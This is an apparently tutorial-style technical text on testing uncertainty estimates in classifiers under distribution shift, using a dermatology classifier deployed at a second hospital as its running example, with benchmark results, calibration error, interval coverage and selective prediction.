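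Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared mutual information with two other measures of disagreement. All three start from a loss, meaning a penalty for a bad prediction. They take each member's distribution in turn as the truth and calculate how much extra loss the ensemble's average prediction would suffer compared with that member's own prediction. The average over the members is the epistemic uncertainty:

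EU = average over m of [expected loss of the average prediction − expected loss of member m's prediction]

With log loss, this is mutual information. With Brier loss, it is the average squared distance between the members' predictions and their mean. With zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, it measures only disagreement about the most likely label. Suppose there are two members, one giving melanoma a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.55, with the remaining probability on mole. Mutual information is 0.12 and the Brier measure is 0.08, but the zero-one measure is zero because melanoma is the most likely label for both members.

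The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and three other datasets served as outliers. The table gives AUROCs for ensembles of five networks, averaged over three runs.

| Outliers | Mutual information | Brier measure | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information also ranked first with two other ways of producing varied predictions. It led the zero-one measure by between 0.04 and 0.13, but its lead over the Brier measure was at most 0.013, which is too small to matter much. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier suggest that log loss does well because it penalizes overconfident predictions, and they warn that the ranking may change with the type of shift. They did not compare mutual information with entropy in this test, so the result is no reason to stop reporting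 entropy.

The *probly* benchmark does not settle that question either, because each method in it uses its own epistemic score. However, two of its methods use the same ten trained networks, so comparing them isolates the effect of the score. One is an ordinary deep ensemble, and the other is a credal wrapper, which records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. These limits define a set of possible predictive distributions, called a credal set, and the score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. In the example with 0.95 and 0.55, melanoma can have any probability between those values, so entropy runs from 0.20 to 0.69 and the score is 0.49.

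The credal score gives more weight to a single member that disagrees than mutual information does. If nine members assign 99% probability to melanoma and one assigns 99% to mole, mutual information is 0.29, compared with 0.64 for an even split. The credal score is 0.64 in both cases. On CIFAR-10, switching to the credal wrapper raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.918 for near outliers and from 0.928 to 0.952 for far ones. The networks were identical, so the whole gain came from the score. Engineers who try several scores on their test outliers and report the best one will get gains of this size partly by luck, so they should choose the score beforehand.

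### Uncertainty about which label applies

No choice of score will help if the classifier is just as confident about vascular lesions as about known types. Li and colleagues argue that we should expect this, as with their cat-dog classifier, because confidence about which known label fits best is different from confidence that any of them fits. Training rewards the network only for finding features that separate the known classes. If the skin-lesion classifier recognises melanomas by their dark, uneven colour, it may place a dark vascular lesion far on the melanoma side of the boundary and label it melanoma with high confidence.

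They show this by withholding classes from training. They trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks, then tested it on dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, with confidence almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. They also trained a larger network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it identified with 95% accuracy, and again withheld dogs. In the network's internal features, dogs overlapped almost completely with cats, and a detector that measures distance in those features got an AUROC of only 0.537.

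When familiar and unfamiliar pictures have overlapping features, the overlap limits every method that uses those features. To estimate this limit, researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups using the network's features. A real detector has no access to the outliers in advance, but the classifier gives a rough idea of how well the features can separate the groups. On ImageNet-OOD, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. Ordinary detectors did worse still, so they were also failing to use differences that were present in the features.

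Ambiguous known cases can also lower the score in a complement test, even when the classifier treats the outliers properly. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects and so have more than one reasonable label. A good classifier should be uncertain which label to give them, although they come from the same source as its training data. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. If the AUROC is 0.95 against clear known pictures and 0.6 against ambiguous ones, and a fifth of the known pictures are ambiguous, the overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88.

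One of their language examples is less convincing. They tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. An uncertainty cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted about 95% of the SNLI pairs. But the SNLI task has the same question and the same three possible answers, so this is a related test. If the model answered the SNLI pairs correctly, its low uncertainty would have been appropriate.

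The engineers could try to fix this by adding a seventh label for "anything else", or by training the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outliers, which researchers call outlier exposure. Li and colleagues tried the extra label with a network trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in changed conditions, such as pictures that came from another collection or had added noise. A hospital that used outlier exposure could therefore get a better complement score but a classifier that makes more mistakes on hospital B's photographs.

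### Confidence far from the training data

Some networks also become more confident the further an input is from their training data. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Four steps explain why confidence rises in an ordinary ReLU network.

1. As long as each unit stays either on or off, the network's raw outputs are linear functions of the input.
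2. The network has a finite number of units, so along any straight line away from the data the switching eventually stops.
3. Beyond that point, the raw output for class k is aₖr + bₖ, where r is the distance along the line, aₖ is a slope and bₖ is a constant.
4. The final layer, called softmax, turns raw outputs into probabilities. The ratio of the probabilities of classes k and j is exp((aₖ − aⱼ)r + bₖ − bⱼ). If class k has the steepest slope, this ratio grows without limit and the probability of class k approaches 1.

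Suppose there are two classes whose slopes differ by 0.1 and whose constants are equal. The classifier's confidence is then 0.73 at a distance of 10, 0.993 at 50 and 0.99995 at 100. An ensemble does not necessarily help. Each member becomes almost certain at large distances, and if they all favour the same class, both entropy and mutual information approach zero.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* suggests this as a possible reason for how the networks behaved in its experiments. The researchers made two artificial datasets in which the correct class probability depends on a point's distance from the centre. Training points become scarce beyond a distance of about 30 in one dataset and 20 in the other. The near test used points at distances of 80 to 120, and the far test used distances of 700 to 1,000. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probability across ensemble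 members or repeated samples.

At both distances, most of the network methods gave one class a probability close to 1, with an uncertainty close to zero. Increasing the training set from 250 to 10,000 points did not correct this. The researchers also searched over network sizes and training settings, but most of the settings that made ReLU networks' predictions less extreme outside the training data produced networks that had learned the original task badly. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a function that levels off, sometimes raised uncertainty without lowering accuracy.

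The networks' high confidence was sometimes justified. In the sparse outer part of one dataset, their probabilities matched the true frequencies almost perfectly, while the Gaussian process's probabilities stayed too close to 0.5. The networks' assumptions suited that dataset, as did those of the curve-fitting networks that happened to continue a wave correctly. On the other dataset, the same tendency toward high confidence led to errors.

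The ReLU argument applies less directly to photographs. A pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data. A blood test can return a value many times higher than any in the training set, so a small network that reads such values is more exposed to the problem. For vascular lesions, overlapping features are the more likely explanation.

### More data and the choice of prior

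Bayesian methods keep many versions of a model and weight each one by how plausible the prior makes it and how well it fits the data. They should be uncertain wherever the plausible versions disagree. But as training data accumulate, fewer versions remain plausible. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited familiar data, epistemic uncertainty would disappear but unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as unfamiliarity.

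A two-class linear model shows how this can happen. Far from the data, every version of the model gives one class almost all the probability, and the sign of its slope determines which. The averaged probability of the first class is therefore the share of versions that slope towards it. If the slopes follow a bell curve whose average is one standard deviation above zero, that share is 84%. Four times as much data roughly halves the standard deviation and raises the share to 98%, and nine times as much raises it to 99.9%. The averaged prediction at a distant point therefore becomes nearly certain even though none of the data are near it.

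Li and colleagues found a similar decline. They trained a final layer on the features of an existing network to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, and estimated the uncertainty of that layer's weights with a Laplace approximation, which puts a bell curve around the best-fitting weights. As they added training data, detection worsened toward the level of a single classifier with fixed weights.

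However, epistemic uncertainty does not always shrink everywhere as training data grow. In the artificial two-class experiments, the Gaussian process stayed uncertain about distant points. The prior determines how the model relates different regions, and therefore whether data in one region reduce its uncertainty in another.

A Gaussian process expresses this relation through a length scale, which sets how quickly the unknown function is likely to change. Suppose such a model, with the usual bell-shaped relation between points, has one exact observation and makes a prediction at a distance of 2. If the length scale is 1, 98% of the original variance remains, compared with only 4% if it is 10. Both calculations follow Bayes' theorem exactly and use the same observation, so exact inference cannot guarantee high uncertainty on a complement test. The engineers would also need a prior that treats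 vascular lesions as different enough from the known types.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* shows the same dependence with simple counts. If s of N observations belong to class 1, and the prior treats the two classes alike with strength α, the estimated probability of class 1 is:

(s + α) / (N + 2α)

After a single observation of class 1, a flat prior with α = 1 gives that class an estimated probability of 2/3, and a stronger prior with α = 10 gives 0.52. As α approaches zero, the estimate approaches 1 and its variance approaches zero, so the model becomes completely certain after one case. Yet only α = 0 makes the estimate match the true frequency on average over repeated samples. A prior that makes the model less certain where data are scarce therefore biases the estimate. This bias hardly matters where data are plentiful, and it is desirable where there are almost none.

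In a neural network, the prior is harder to inspect. The engineers choose an architecture and perhaps a distribution over weights, and these choices imply what the network will predict about lesions it has never seen. A Gaussian process can also fail. When the researchers trained one on two classes with identical distributions, it correctly kept the probability near 0.5, but its fitted variance shrank as they added data, until its reported uncertainty was close to zero everywhere.

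### Distance-aware, credal and Bayesian methods

Several methods try to make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* proposed SNGP, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Inputs far apart should then remain far apart inside the network, so the last layer can respond to the distance. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) also limits the stretching, but it fits a Gaussian density to the features of each known class and treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

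The table gives AUROCs from the *probly* benchmark for these and some other methods, averaged over three runs. The networks were trained on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
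| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.778 |

SNGP did worse than the single network in all four columns. DDU did better in three but much worse on near ImageNet outliers, the case most like a vascular lesion among other skin lesions. Li and colleagues found a related weakness in methods that measure distance in a network's features. Many features don't help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar pictures, and they add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but choosing them required access to the outliers. In one network, the features that best detected one outlier set made detection worse on others.

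DDU also leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. It may flag a vascular lesion as strange while the predictive distribution still gives melanoma a probability of 0.95. The warning is useful if the hospital shows it to the doctor, but the engineers should then report separate results for the warning and the probabilities.

The credal wrapper did best in every column of the table. It requires ten networks, though, and its gain over a single network is modest on ImageNet. Hofman, Damke and colleagues estimate that an ensemble-based ImageNet model takes about 25 hours to train and a single one about 3. Using credal sets does not guarantee a good score. A method that needs less compute and builds them around one network scored 0.644 on near ImageNet outliers and 0.678 on far ones, well below the ordinary classifier.

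The Bayesian results are mixed, as the Laplace approximation beat the single network on ImageNet but lost to it on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling, which is not Bayesian, reached AUROCs of 0.788 and 0.803 on ImageNet. It only divides a trained network's raw outputs by one number, so it adds no knowledge about unfamiliar pictures. But with more than two classes, it can change which of two pictures has the higher uncertainty, and therefore the AUROC.

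The near ImageNet scores may also be too low. They average two outlier sets, and in one of them, SSB-hard, Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in about four out of ten pictures. Part of the shortfall from a perfect score may therefore come from the pictures rather than the methods.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues note that researchers mostly use this kind of detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, which should be highest when an input comes from a distribution the model has never seen. This is a good reason to run a complement test, but the proxy is loose. A measure that finds outliers well may be a poor guide to what the model still needs to learn. Hofman, Damke and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model selects the unlabelled cases to be labelled. Epistemic uncertainty should suit this task, since it is the part of uncertainty that more data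 can reduce. Yet on one artificial dataset, a deep ensemble averaged 85.7% accuracy when it selected cases by total uncertainty and 78.3% when it selected them by epistemic uncertainty. On two other datasets there was almost no difference.

A complement test is easier to justify as a direct test of behaviour. The hospital will see vascular lesions, so it needs to know what probabilities the classifier will assign to them.

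### What a low score can prove

A low AUROC on vascular lesions means that the chosen uncertainty score does not reliably rank them above known types, so the hospital cannot rely on the score to find them. The classifier is not necessarily overconfident. It might give vascular lesions an average confidence of 0.4, which is suitably low, and still have a low AUROC because many of the known lesions are ambiguous too. To check whether this is the cause, the hospital can plot the uncertainties of both groups or recalculate the AUROC without the known photographs that dermatologists disagree about.

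If the classifier really is confident about vascular lesions, the engineers can look for where the difference between these and the known lesions is lost. Their earlier check with a classifier trained on all seven types shows whether the photographs contain the difference. If they do, the engineers can train a simple linear classifier on the original network's features, using half of the vascular lesions and half of the known ones, and test it on the rest. Success would mean that the features contain the difference and that a better score might detect it. Failure would suggest that the network lost the difference while learning the six known types, so changing the score would be unlikely to help much. But the linear classifier may also fail because it has only 50 vascular lesions to learn from, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success.

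A low score for one withheld class is weak evidence about the others. When Ahmed and Courville withheld each class in turn, the same method did far better with deer than with automobiles. A low score also does not show how the classifier will behave at hospital B. The features that separate the six known types may still work there, so the classifier may have good reason to be confident.

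## Building a related test from a new source of the same task

To learn how far to trust the classifier at hospital B, the engineers need labelled photographs from there and a comparable set from hospital A. The two hospitals differ in their doctors and patients as well as their cameras, and some of these differences can look like faults in the classifier.

### Choosing what to hold out

1. Name the factor that will change in use, such as the hospital, camera, country or year.
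2. Split the data by whole groups, so that no hospital (or camera, or year) appears in both the training data and the related test.
3. Keep the list of labels fixed, and write down the rule for assigning each one.
4. Set aside an in-distribution test set of about the same size as the new one.
5. Collect labels for the new source from people who have not seen the classifier's answers.

The engineers should also split hospital A's photographs by group, in this case by patient. Suppose a patient has three photographs of one mole, and a random split puts two in the training set and one in the test set. The classifier may get the test photograph right because that photograph closely resembles the other two. This would inflate both the measured accuracy at hospital A and the apparent drop at hospital B. The engineers should also check that no patient attended both hospitals.

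A small in-distribution set makes the estimate of the drop less precise. With 600 independent photographs from each hospital, a drop from 90% to 80% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With only 60 from hospital A and still 600 from the other hospital, the margin is about 8 points.

### What existing benchmarks hold out

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets that test models on new sources or on groups that are rare in training. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) consists of three tasks, built mostly from the data of the Russian technology company Yandex. The table shows the splits for four of these datasets.

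| Task | Training data | New source | In-distribution comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue (Koh and colleagues) | 3 hospitals, 302,436 image patches | Another hospital, 85,054 patches | 33,560 patches from the training slides |
| Naming animals (Koh and colleagues) | 243 cameras, 129,809 photographs | 48 other cameras, 42,791 photographs | 8,154 photographs from the training cameras on other days |
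| Classifying cloud and precipitation (Malinin and colleagues) | September to 8 April; tropical, dry and mild climates; 3,129,592 rows | 14 May to 8 July; snow and polar climates; 576,626 rows | 561,105 rows from the training months and climates |
| Predicting vehicle movement (Malinin and colleagues) | Moscow without rain or snow, 388,406 scenes | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in any weather, 9,939 scenes | 26,865 Moscow scenes without rain or snow |

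In the tumour task, the question and its two answers stay the same, and half the patches in every set contain tumour. The main change is probably how each hospital stains its slides. Average accuracy was 93.2% on the in-distribution patches and 70.3% at the new hospital. But the in-distribution patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which may explain part of the gap. Holding back whole slides from the training hospitals would give a fairer comparison.

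The animal dataset handles this better. Its cameras take a burst of similar photographs when they detect movement, and Koh and colleagues kept each burst in a single set. They also assigned the cameras to training and test at random, so photographs from the new cameras should be about as hard to classify as those from the old ones.

The weather test changes the season and the climate together, so researchers can't tell which one caused a drop in accuracy. Leaving out two whole climate types also makes the test similar to a complement test on a held-out region. The full dataset covers every climate for a year, so researchers can split it again to separate the two factors, for example by keeping the climates fixed and changing only the months.

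The driving task is to predict a vehicle's path over the next five seconds, given the previous five. The Moscow scenes were sampled to favour those in which Yandex's existing system made mistakes, so they are not typical of Moscow driving. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) still uses this dataset to test whether a method can detect the change of conditions.

Engineers can also re-collect a test set by gathering new examples for a task that already has training data. A well-known case is ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs of ImageNet's classes. Yu and colleagues note that when a test set has no training data of its own, researchers usually use it to test models already trained on ImageNet.

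Malinin and colleagues did something similar for translation from English into Russian. They trained on mostly formal text, then used an earlier project's software to collect 3,000 sentences from the discussion site Reddit. They also collected a new set of news sentences. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. An ensemble scored 32.7 on an older news set, 30.1 on the new one and 21.5 on the Reddit sentences. The score fell by 2.6 points when only the news source changed, so even a re-collected set meant to match the original needs its own baseline.

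More recent work mostly reuses and extends these datasets. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, combine the tumour and animal tasks with six others, including mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. They list what changes in each. Only the scanner changes for the mammograms, while the scanner, the patients and the share who are ill all change for the chest X-rays.

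A benchmark of "real-world shifts" can mix related tests with other kinds. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) includes a related test in which the model trains on satellite images from some African countries and is tested on images from others. In another task, the model estimates the volume of a heart chamber. It trains on images from the end of a contraction and is tested on images from just before one, when the volume is larger. This is closer to a complement test, because the source stays the same and the range of answers changes.

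### Harder cases and harmless changes

Hospital B's photographs might be harder to classify, even for a model trained there. To find out, the engineers can replace some of hospital A's training photographs with photographs from hospital B, retrain the model, and test it on hospital B's remaining patients. If accuracy recovers, the original model did poorly because hospital B's photographs were unfamiliar. If it doesn't, the cases may be harder, or the engineers may have added too few photographs.

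Koh and colleagues found a case of the second kind in records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon. Accuracy differed widely between places and racial groups, and training specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not narrow the differences. The classifier should be less certain in either case, but more data from hospital B would help mainly with unfamiliarity.

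Koh and colleagues also left out datasets on which accuracy barely fell, including a collection of driving scenes in which models recognised objects about equally well across weather, times and places. Leaving these out makes sense for a benchmark of accuracy but is a drawback for testing uncertainty. A model whose uncertainty rises on all unfamiliar data would seem to behave correctly if errors rose on every new source. The engineers should therefore include at least one new source on which the classifier still does well, and check that its uncertainty stays low there.

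### Why added blur is not a new hospital

The engineers could avoid most of this work by blurring hospital A's photographs. A transformed test keeps the same class proportions and needs no new labels, because blurring a photograph doesn't change the diagnosis. The engineers can also increase the blur in steps and check at each step whether uncertainty rises with the errors, whereas hospital B gives them a single change of unknown size.

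The weakness is that blur may not resemble anything that changes between hospitals. Roschewitz and colleagues criticize most studies of calibration under shift for relying entirely on artificial corruptions. Koh and colleagues cite work in which models were robust to corrupted images but not to a change of dataset. They also cite a study in which training with artificial blur helped on photographs that were really blurry, so results can carry over when the artificial change matches the real one.

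The transformed test can therefore help explain the drop in accuracy at hospital B. If hospital B's camera takes blurrier pictures, the engineers can measure the blur and apply the same amount to hospital A's photographs. If accuracy on those photographs then falls from 90% to 88%, blur probably explains about 2 of the 10 points lost at hospital B, and the engineers have to look for other causes of the rest.

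### Labelling rules that differ

Suppose hospital A labels a doubtful lesion as melanoma until a biopsy rules it out, while hospital B labels it as a mole. The classifier learned hospital A's rule, so some of its "errors" at hospital B are only differences in how the two hospitals label lesions. Confidence in those answers would look misplaced even though the classifier was following the rule it was taught.

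To check for this, hospital A's doctors can relabel hospital B's 600 photographs without seeing the existing labels. The classifier makes 120 errors by hospital B's labels. Suppose hospital A's doctors agree with the classifier on 48 of these but reject 24 answers that hospital B counted as right. The classifier then makes 120 − 48 + 24 = 96 errors by hospital A's rule, so its accuracy is 84% instead of 80%. Four of the ten points lost would come from the difference in labelling. Later biopsy results could show which hospital's rule is closer to the truth.

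Existing benchmarks have similar problems. In the animal dataset, some ecologists label a whole burst of frames with one species, including the empty frames, while others label each frame separately. Koh and colleagues say this affects the old and new cameras equally, so it should lower both scores. The problem is more serious for the Reddit translations, because Malinin and colleagues had the English sentences corrected before translators worked on them. A translation that preserves the original's slang or mistakes could therefore lose points.

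### Class proportions and new classes

A different mix of lesions can lower accuracy even if every type looks the same at both hospitals. Suppose the classifier identifies 70% of melanomas and 94% of each other type at hospital A. With equal numbers of the six types, its accuracy there is 90%. If hospital B is a cancer centre where half the photographs show melanomas, the expected accuracy is:

Σ qₖaₖ = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.82

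Here qₖ is the share of type k at hospital B and aₖ is the accuracy on that type at hospital A. The new mix alone would explain 8 of the 10 points lost. The same calculation with average entropy in place of accuracy shows how much of a rise in uncertainty the mix explains. The engineers should report the reweighted results beside the ordinary ones, since hospital B's doctors will work with the real mix.

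The weather data show such a change. Always guessing the most common class would be right for 37.9% of in-distribution rows and 30.0% of shifted rows. In the animal dataset, the size of the drop depends on how the score weights the classes. Average accuracy fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on the new cameras, but macro F1, which weights every species equally, fell from 47.0 to 31.0.

Data from a new source can also contain classes missing from the training data, which is easy to overlook. Koh and colleagues removed test photographs of species missing from the training data. Malinin and colleagues instead added two artificial rows to the weather training data so that every class appeared at least once, and set every measurement in those rows to its average value. A model can learn almost nothing about a class from such a row, so for any class with no other examples, the test is effectively a complement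 test.

At hospital B, staff may have recorded vascular lesions as moles because the form had only six boxes. The engineers should ask for the original diagnoses, move any lesions outside the six types to the complement test, and report how many they moved. Thirty vascular lesions among 600 photographs could raise the error rate by as much as 5 percentage points.

### One new hospital is a sample of one

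In the tumour task, Koh and colleagues used a fourth hospital to choose settings and a fifth for the final test. They chose the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive. The same models averaged 84.9% accuracy at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, so a developer with data from only one of them would have estimated accuracy at new hospitals very differently depending on which one it was.

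The large number of patches does not solve this problem. The 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide tend to be right or wrong together. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases they are worth is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of patches, m is the number per slide and ρ is the correlation between results on the same slide. If ρ is only 0.1, the 85,054 patches give about as much information as 100 independent ones. Even a perfect measurement at this hospital would not show how much results vary between hospitals.

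The engineers should therefore add hospitals C and D if they can, and report each hospital's result separately. If they have only hospital B, they should present the result as a finding about hospital B.

### Tuning on the new source

The rule against tuning on the test outliers applies here too. Unless every new hospital will supply labelled photographs for tuning, the engineers should choose the settings with hospital A or C and keep all of hospital B for the final test. Malinin and colleagues do this in the driving task by taking the shifted development data from three other towns.

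It is less clear whether to tune on hospital A or C. Koh and colleagues found that tuning on a separate shifted source worked at least as well as tuning on in-distribution data, but they cite an earlier study that found the opposite on datasets with fewer sources that varied more. Roschewitz and colleagues were stricter and chose their training settings based on in-distribution results, because a developer would not have the shifted test data in advance.

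Yu and colleagues warn that pretraining can undermine a related test as well as a complement test, so the engineers should check whether the pretraining data include any photographs that hospital B has published. They should also record every evaluation on hospital B's photographs. If the record shows that they adjusted the classifier after seeing those results, they need a new hospital for the final test.

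## Scoring a related test against actual errors

At hospital B, the engineers can compare the classifier's confidence with its errors. They need one score for whether confidence fell by the right amount and another for whether the classifier is less confident about the photographs it gets wrong. A classifier can do well on either score and badly on the other.

### How far confidence should have fallen

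Suppose the classifier is still right on 90% of hospital A's photographs but on only 75% of hospital B's, a larger drop than in the earlier example. Its average confidence is 91% at A and 88% at B. Confidence falls by 3 percentage points while accuracy falls by 15, so the gap between them grows from 1 point to 13. At hospital B, the classifier's confidence implies 72 errors in 600 photographs, but it makes 150.

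An average can hide gaps that cancel out, for instance if the classifier is too confident about moles and not confident enough about melanomas. The engineers therefore sort the photographs into bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of photographs in each bin, is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (nⱼ / N) · |aⱼ − cⱼ|

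Here nⱼ is the number of photographs in bin j, N is the total, aⱼ is the accuracy in the bin and cⱼ is the average confidence. The table shows invented results with three bins.

| Confidence | A: photographs | A: average confidence | A: right | B: photographs | B: average confidence | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 41 (68%) | 120 | 0.70 | 60 (50%) |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 120 | 0.85 | 101 (84%) | 120 | 0.85 | 84 (70%) |
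| Above 0.9 | 420 | 0.96 | 398 (95%) | 360 | 0.95 | 306 (85%) |
| All | 600 | 0.91 | 540 (90%) | 600 | 0.88 | 450 (75%) |

At hospital B, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. It equals the overall gap because the classifier is overconfident in every bin. At hospital A, the ECE is about 0.01.

ECE's weakness is that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose the classifier gives 100 photographs a confidence of 0.81 and gets all of them right, then gives another 100 a confidence of 0.89 and gets 70 right. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85%, so its gap is zero. If that bin were split at 0.85, each half would have a gap of 0.19.

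Very narrow bins can instead show a gap by chance, because each contains only a few photographs. With ten photographs in a bin and a confidence of 0.9, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average gap of about 0.07. The engineers should therefore use the same bins and similar numbers of photographs for both hospitals, and check that the result holds with different bins.

### Coverage of prediction intervals

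Some models predict a number, such as the area of a lesion, and give an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability. The engineers can check this by counting:

interval coverage = (cases whose true value lies inside the interval) / (all cases)

If a model's 90% intervals contain the true value for 492 of 600 lesions, coverage is 82% and the model is overconfident. The engineers should also report the average length of the intervals, because a model could reach full coverage by always giving an interval from zero to the size of the whole picture.

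Gustafsson and colleagues tested five basic methods of producing intervals. They adjusted each method's intervals until exactly 90% of them contained the true value on validation data from the training source. On two artificial datasets with no shift, coverage on new test data stayed very close to 90%. The table shows the results on four of their real datasets when the source changed.

| Quantity to predict | Training source | Test source | Coverage of 90% intervals |
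|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | About 82% for the best method |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Two collections of slides | Slides from another institution | 55% to 70% for most methods |
| Area of buildings from the air | Austin and Chicago | Rural Austria | About 81% for the best method |
| Wealth of a region from satellite images | Some African countries | Other African countries | 82% to 89% |

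One of the five methods, conformal prediction, has a mathematical coverage guarantee. In its simplest form, it measures the model's errors on validation data and finds the size that 90% of them do not exceed. If that size is 40 pixels, every new prediction gets an interval of 40 pixels on either side. The guarantee assumes that validation and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a change of hospital usually breaks this assumption. The interval has the same length for every picture, so the model's stated uncertainty cannot rise at a new hospital. Yet on the cell nuclei, conformal prediction clearly had the best coverage of the five methods. The methods that could have widened their intervals did worse, and Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why.

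These results show that intervals with the right coverage on data from one source can be badly wrong on data from another. They date from 2023 and come from small images and one type of network, so they can't be used to rank today's methods.

### Whether the least certain answers are the wrong ones

Hospital B may not need every photograph diagnosed automatically. In selective prediction, a model declines its least certain cases and passes them to a person. Risk is the error rate among the cases it answers, and coverage is the share of all cases it answers, which is different from the coverage of an interval.

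Suppose the engineers used hospital A's results to set a confidence cut-off of 0.9. At hospital A, the classifier answers 70% of photographs and gets 5% of those wrong. At hospital B, with the same cut-off, it answers 60% and gets 15% of those wrong. It declines more cases at hospital B, as it should, but the answers that reach the doctor are wrong three times as often as the engineers planned for.

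A risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every possible cut-off. At hospital B it passes through these points:

| Share answered | Classifier | Random order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% wrong | 25% wrong | 0% wrong |
| 80% | 19% wrong | 25% wrong | 6% wrong |
| 100% | 25% wrong | 25% wrong | 25% wrong |

The area under this curve, or AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It rises when a model makes more errors, even if the model's confidence ranks its answers equally well. To measure the ranking alone, the engineers can use the AUROC for wrong versus right answers, which is the chance that a random wrong answer has lower confidence than a random right one. If photographs in the same bin count as ties, the AUROC is 0.70 at hospital A and 0.68 at hospital B. The classifier's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers almost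 as well at B as at A, although its calibration error is about ten times as large at B.

Conversely, calibration can improve while confidence still fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model that states its confidence in words, on patches of bowel tissue. The model was right about 40% of the time but nearly always gave a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by one number, cut the ECE from 0.553 to 0.106 by moving nearly every confidence to about 0.5, much closer to the true accuracy. On an external test set, 96% of patches had exactly the same confidence before scaling, and the AUROC for wrong against right answers was 0.528. A doctor still could not use the scaled confidences to decide which answers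 to check.

A classifier that gave every answer at hospital B a confidence of 0.75 would have an ECE of zero. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, relies mainly on the Brier score and log loss and uses ECE only as a secondary check.

In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe how it splits into three parts:

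Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

For hospital B, treat every photograph in a bin as having the bin's average confidence.

- Uncertainty is the score for always giving the overall accuracy as the confidence, which is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
- Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins, and comes to 0.0190.
- Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, 0.0185.

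The total is 0.187, almost the same as for a constant confidence of 0.75. The classifier's confidence carries some information about which of its answers are wrong, but its overconfidence raises the score by almost exactly as much as that information lowers it. If its confidence matched the accuracy in each bin, the score would be 0.169.

Gustafsson and colleagues also tried selective prediction, using methods that decline a picture if its features look unlike the training data. On artificial pictures with cell counts outside the training range, the best of these methods raised one model's interval coverage from about 54% to 89%, but it answered only 54% of cases. It barely helped on the real datasets. In the heart-volume task, it declined 29% of cases and raised interval coverage from 73% to 75%. A picture can look unusual and still be easy to measure, so declining unusual pictures is not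 a reliable way to decline the ones the model is likely to get wrong.

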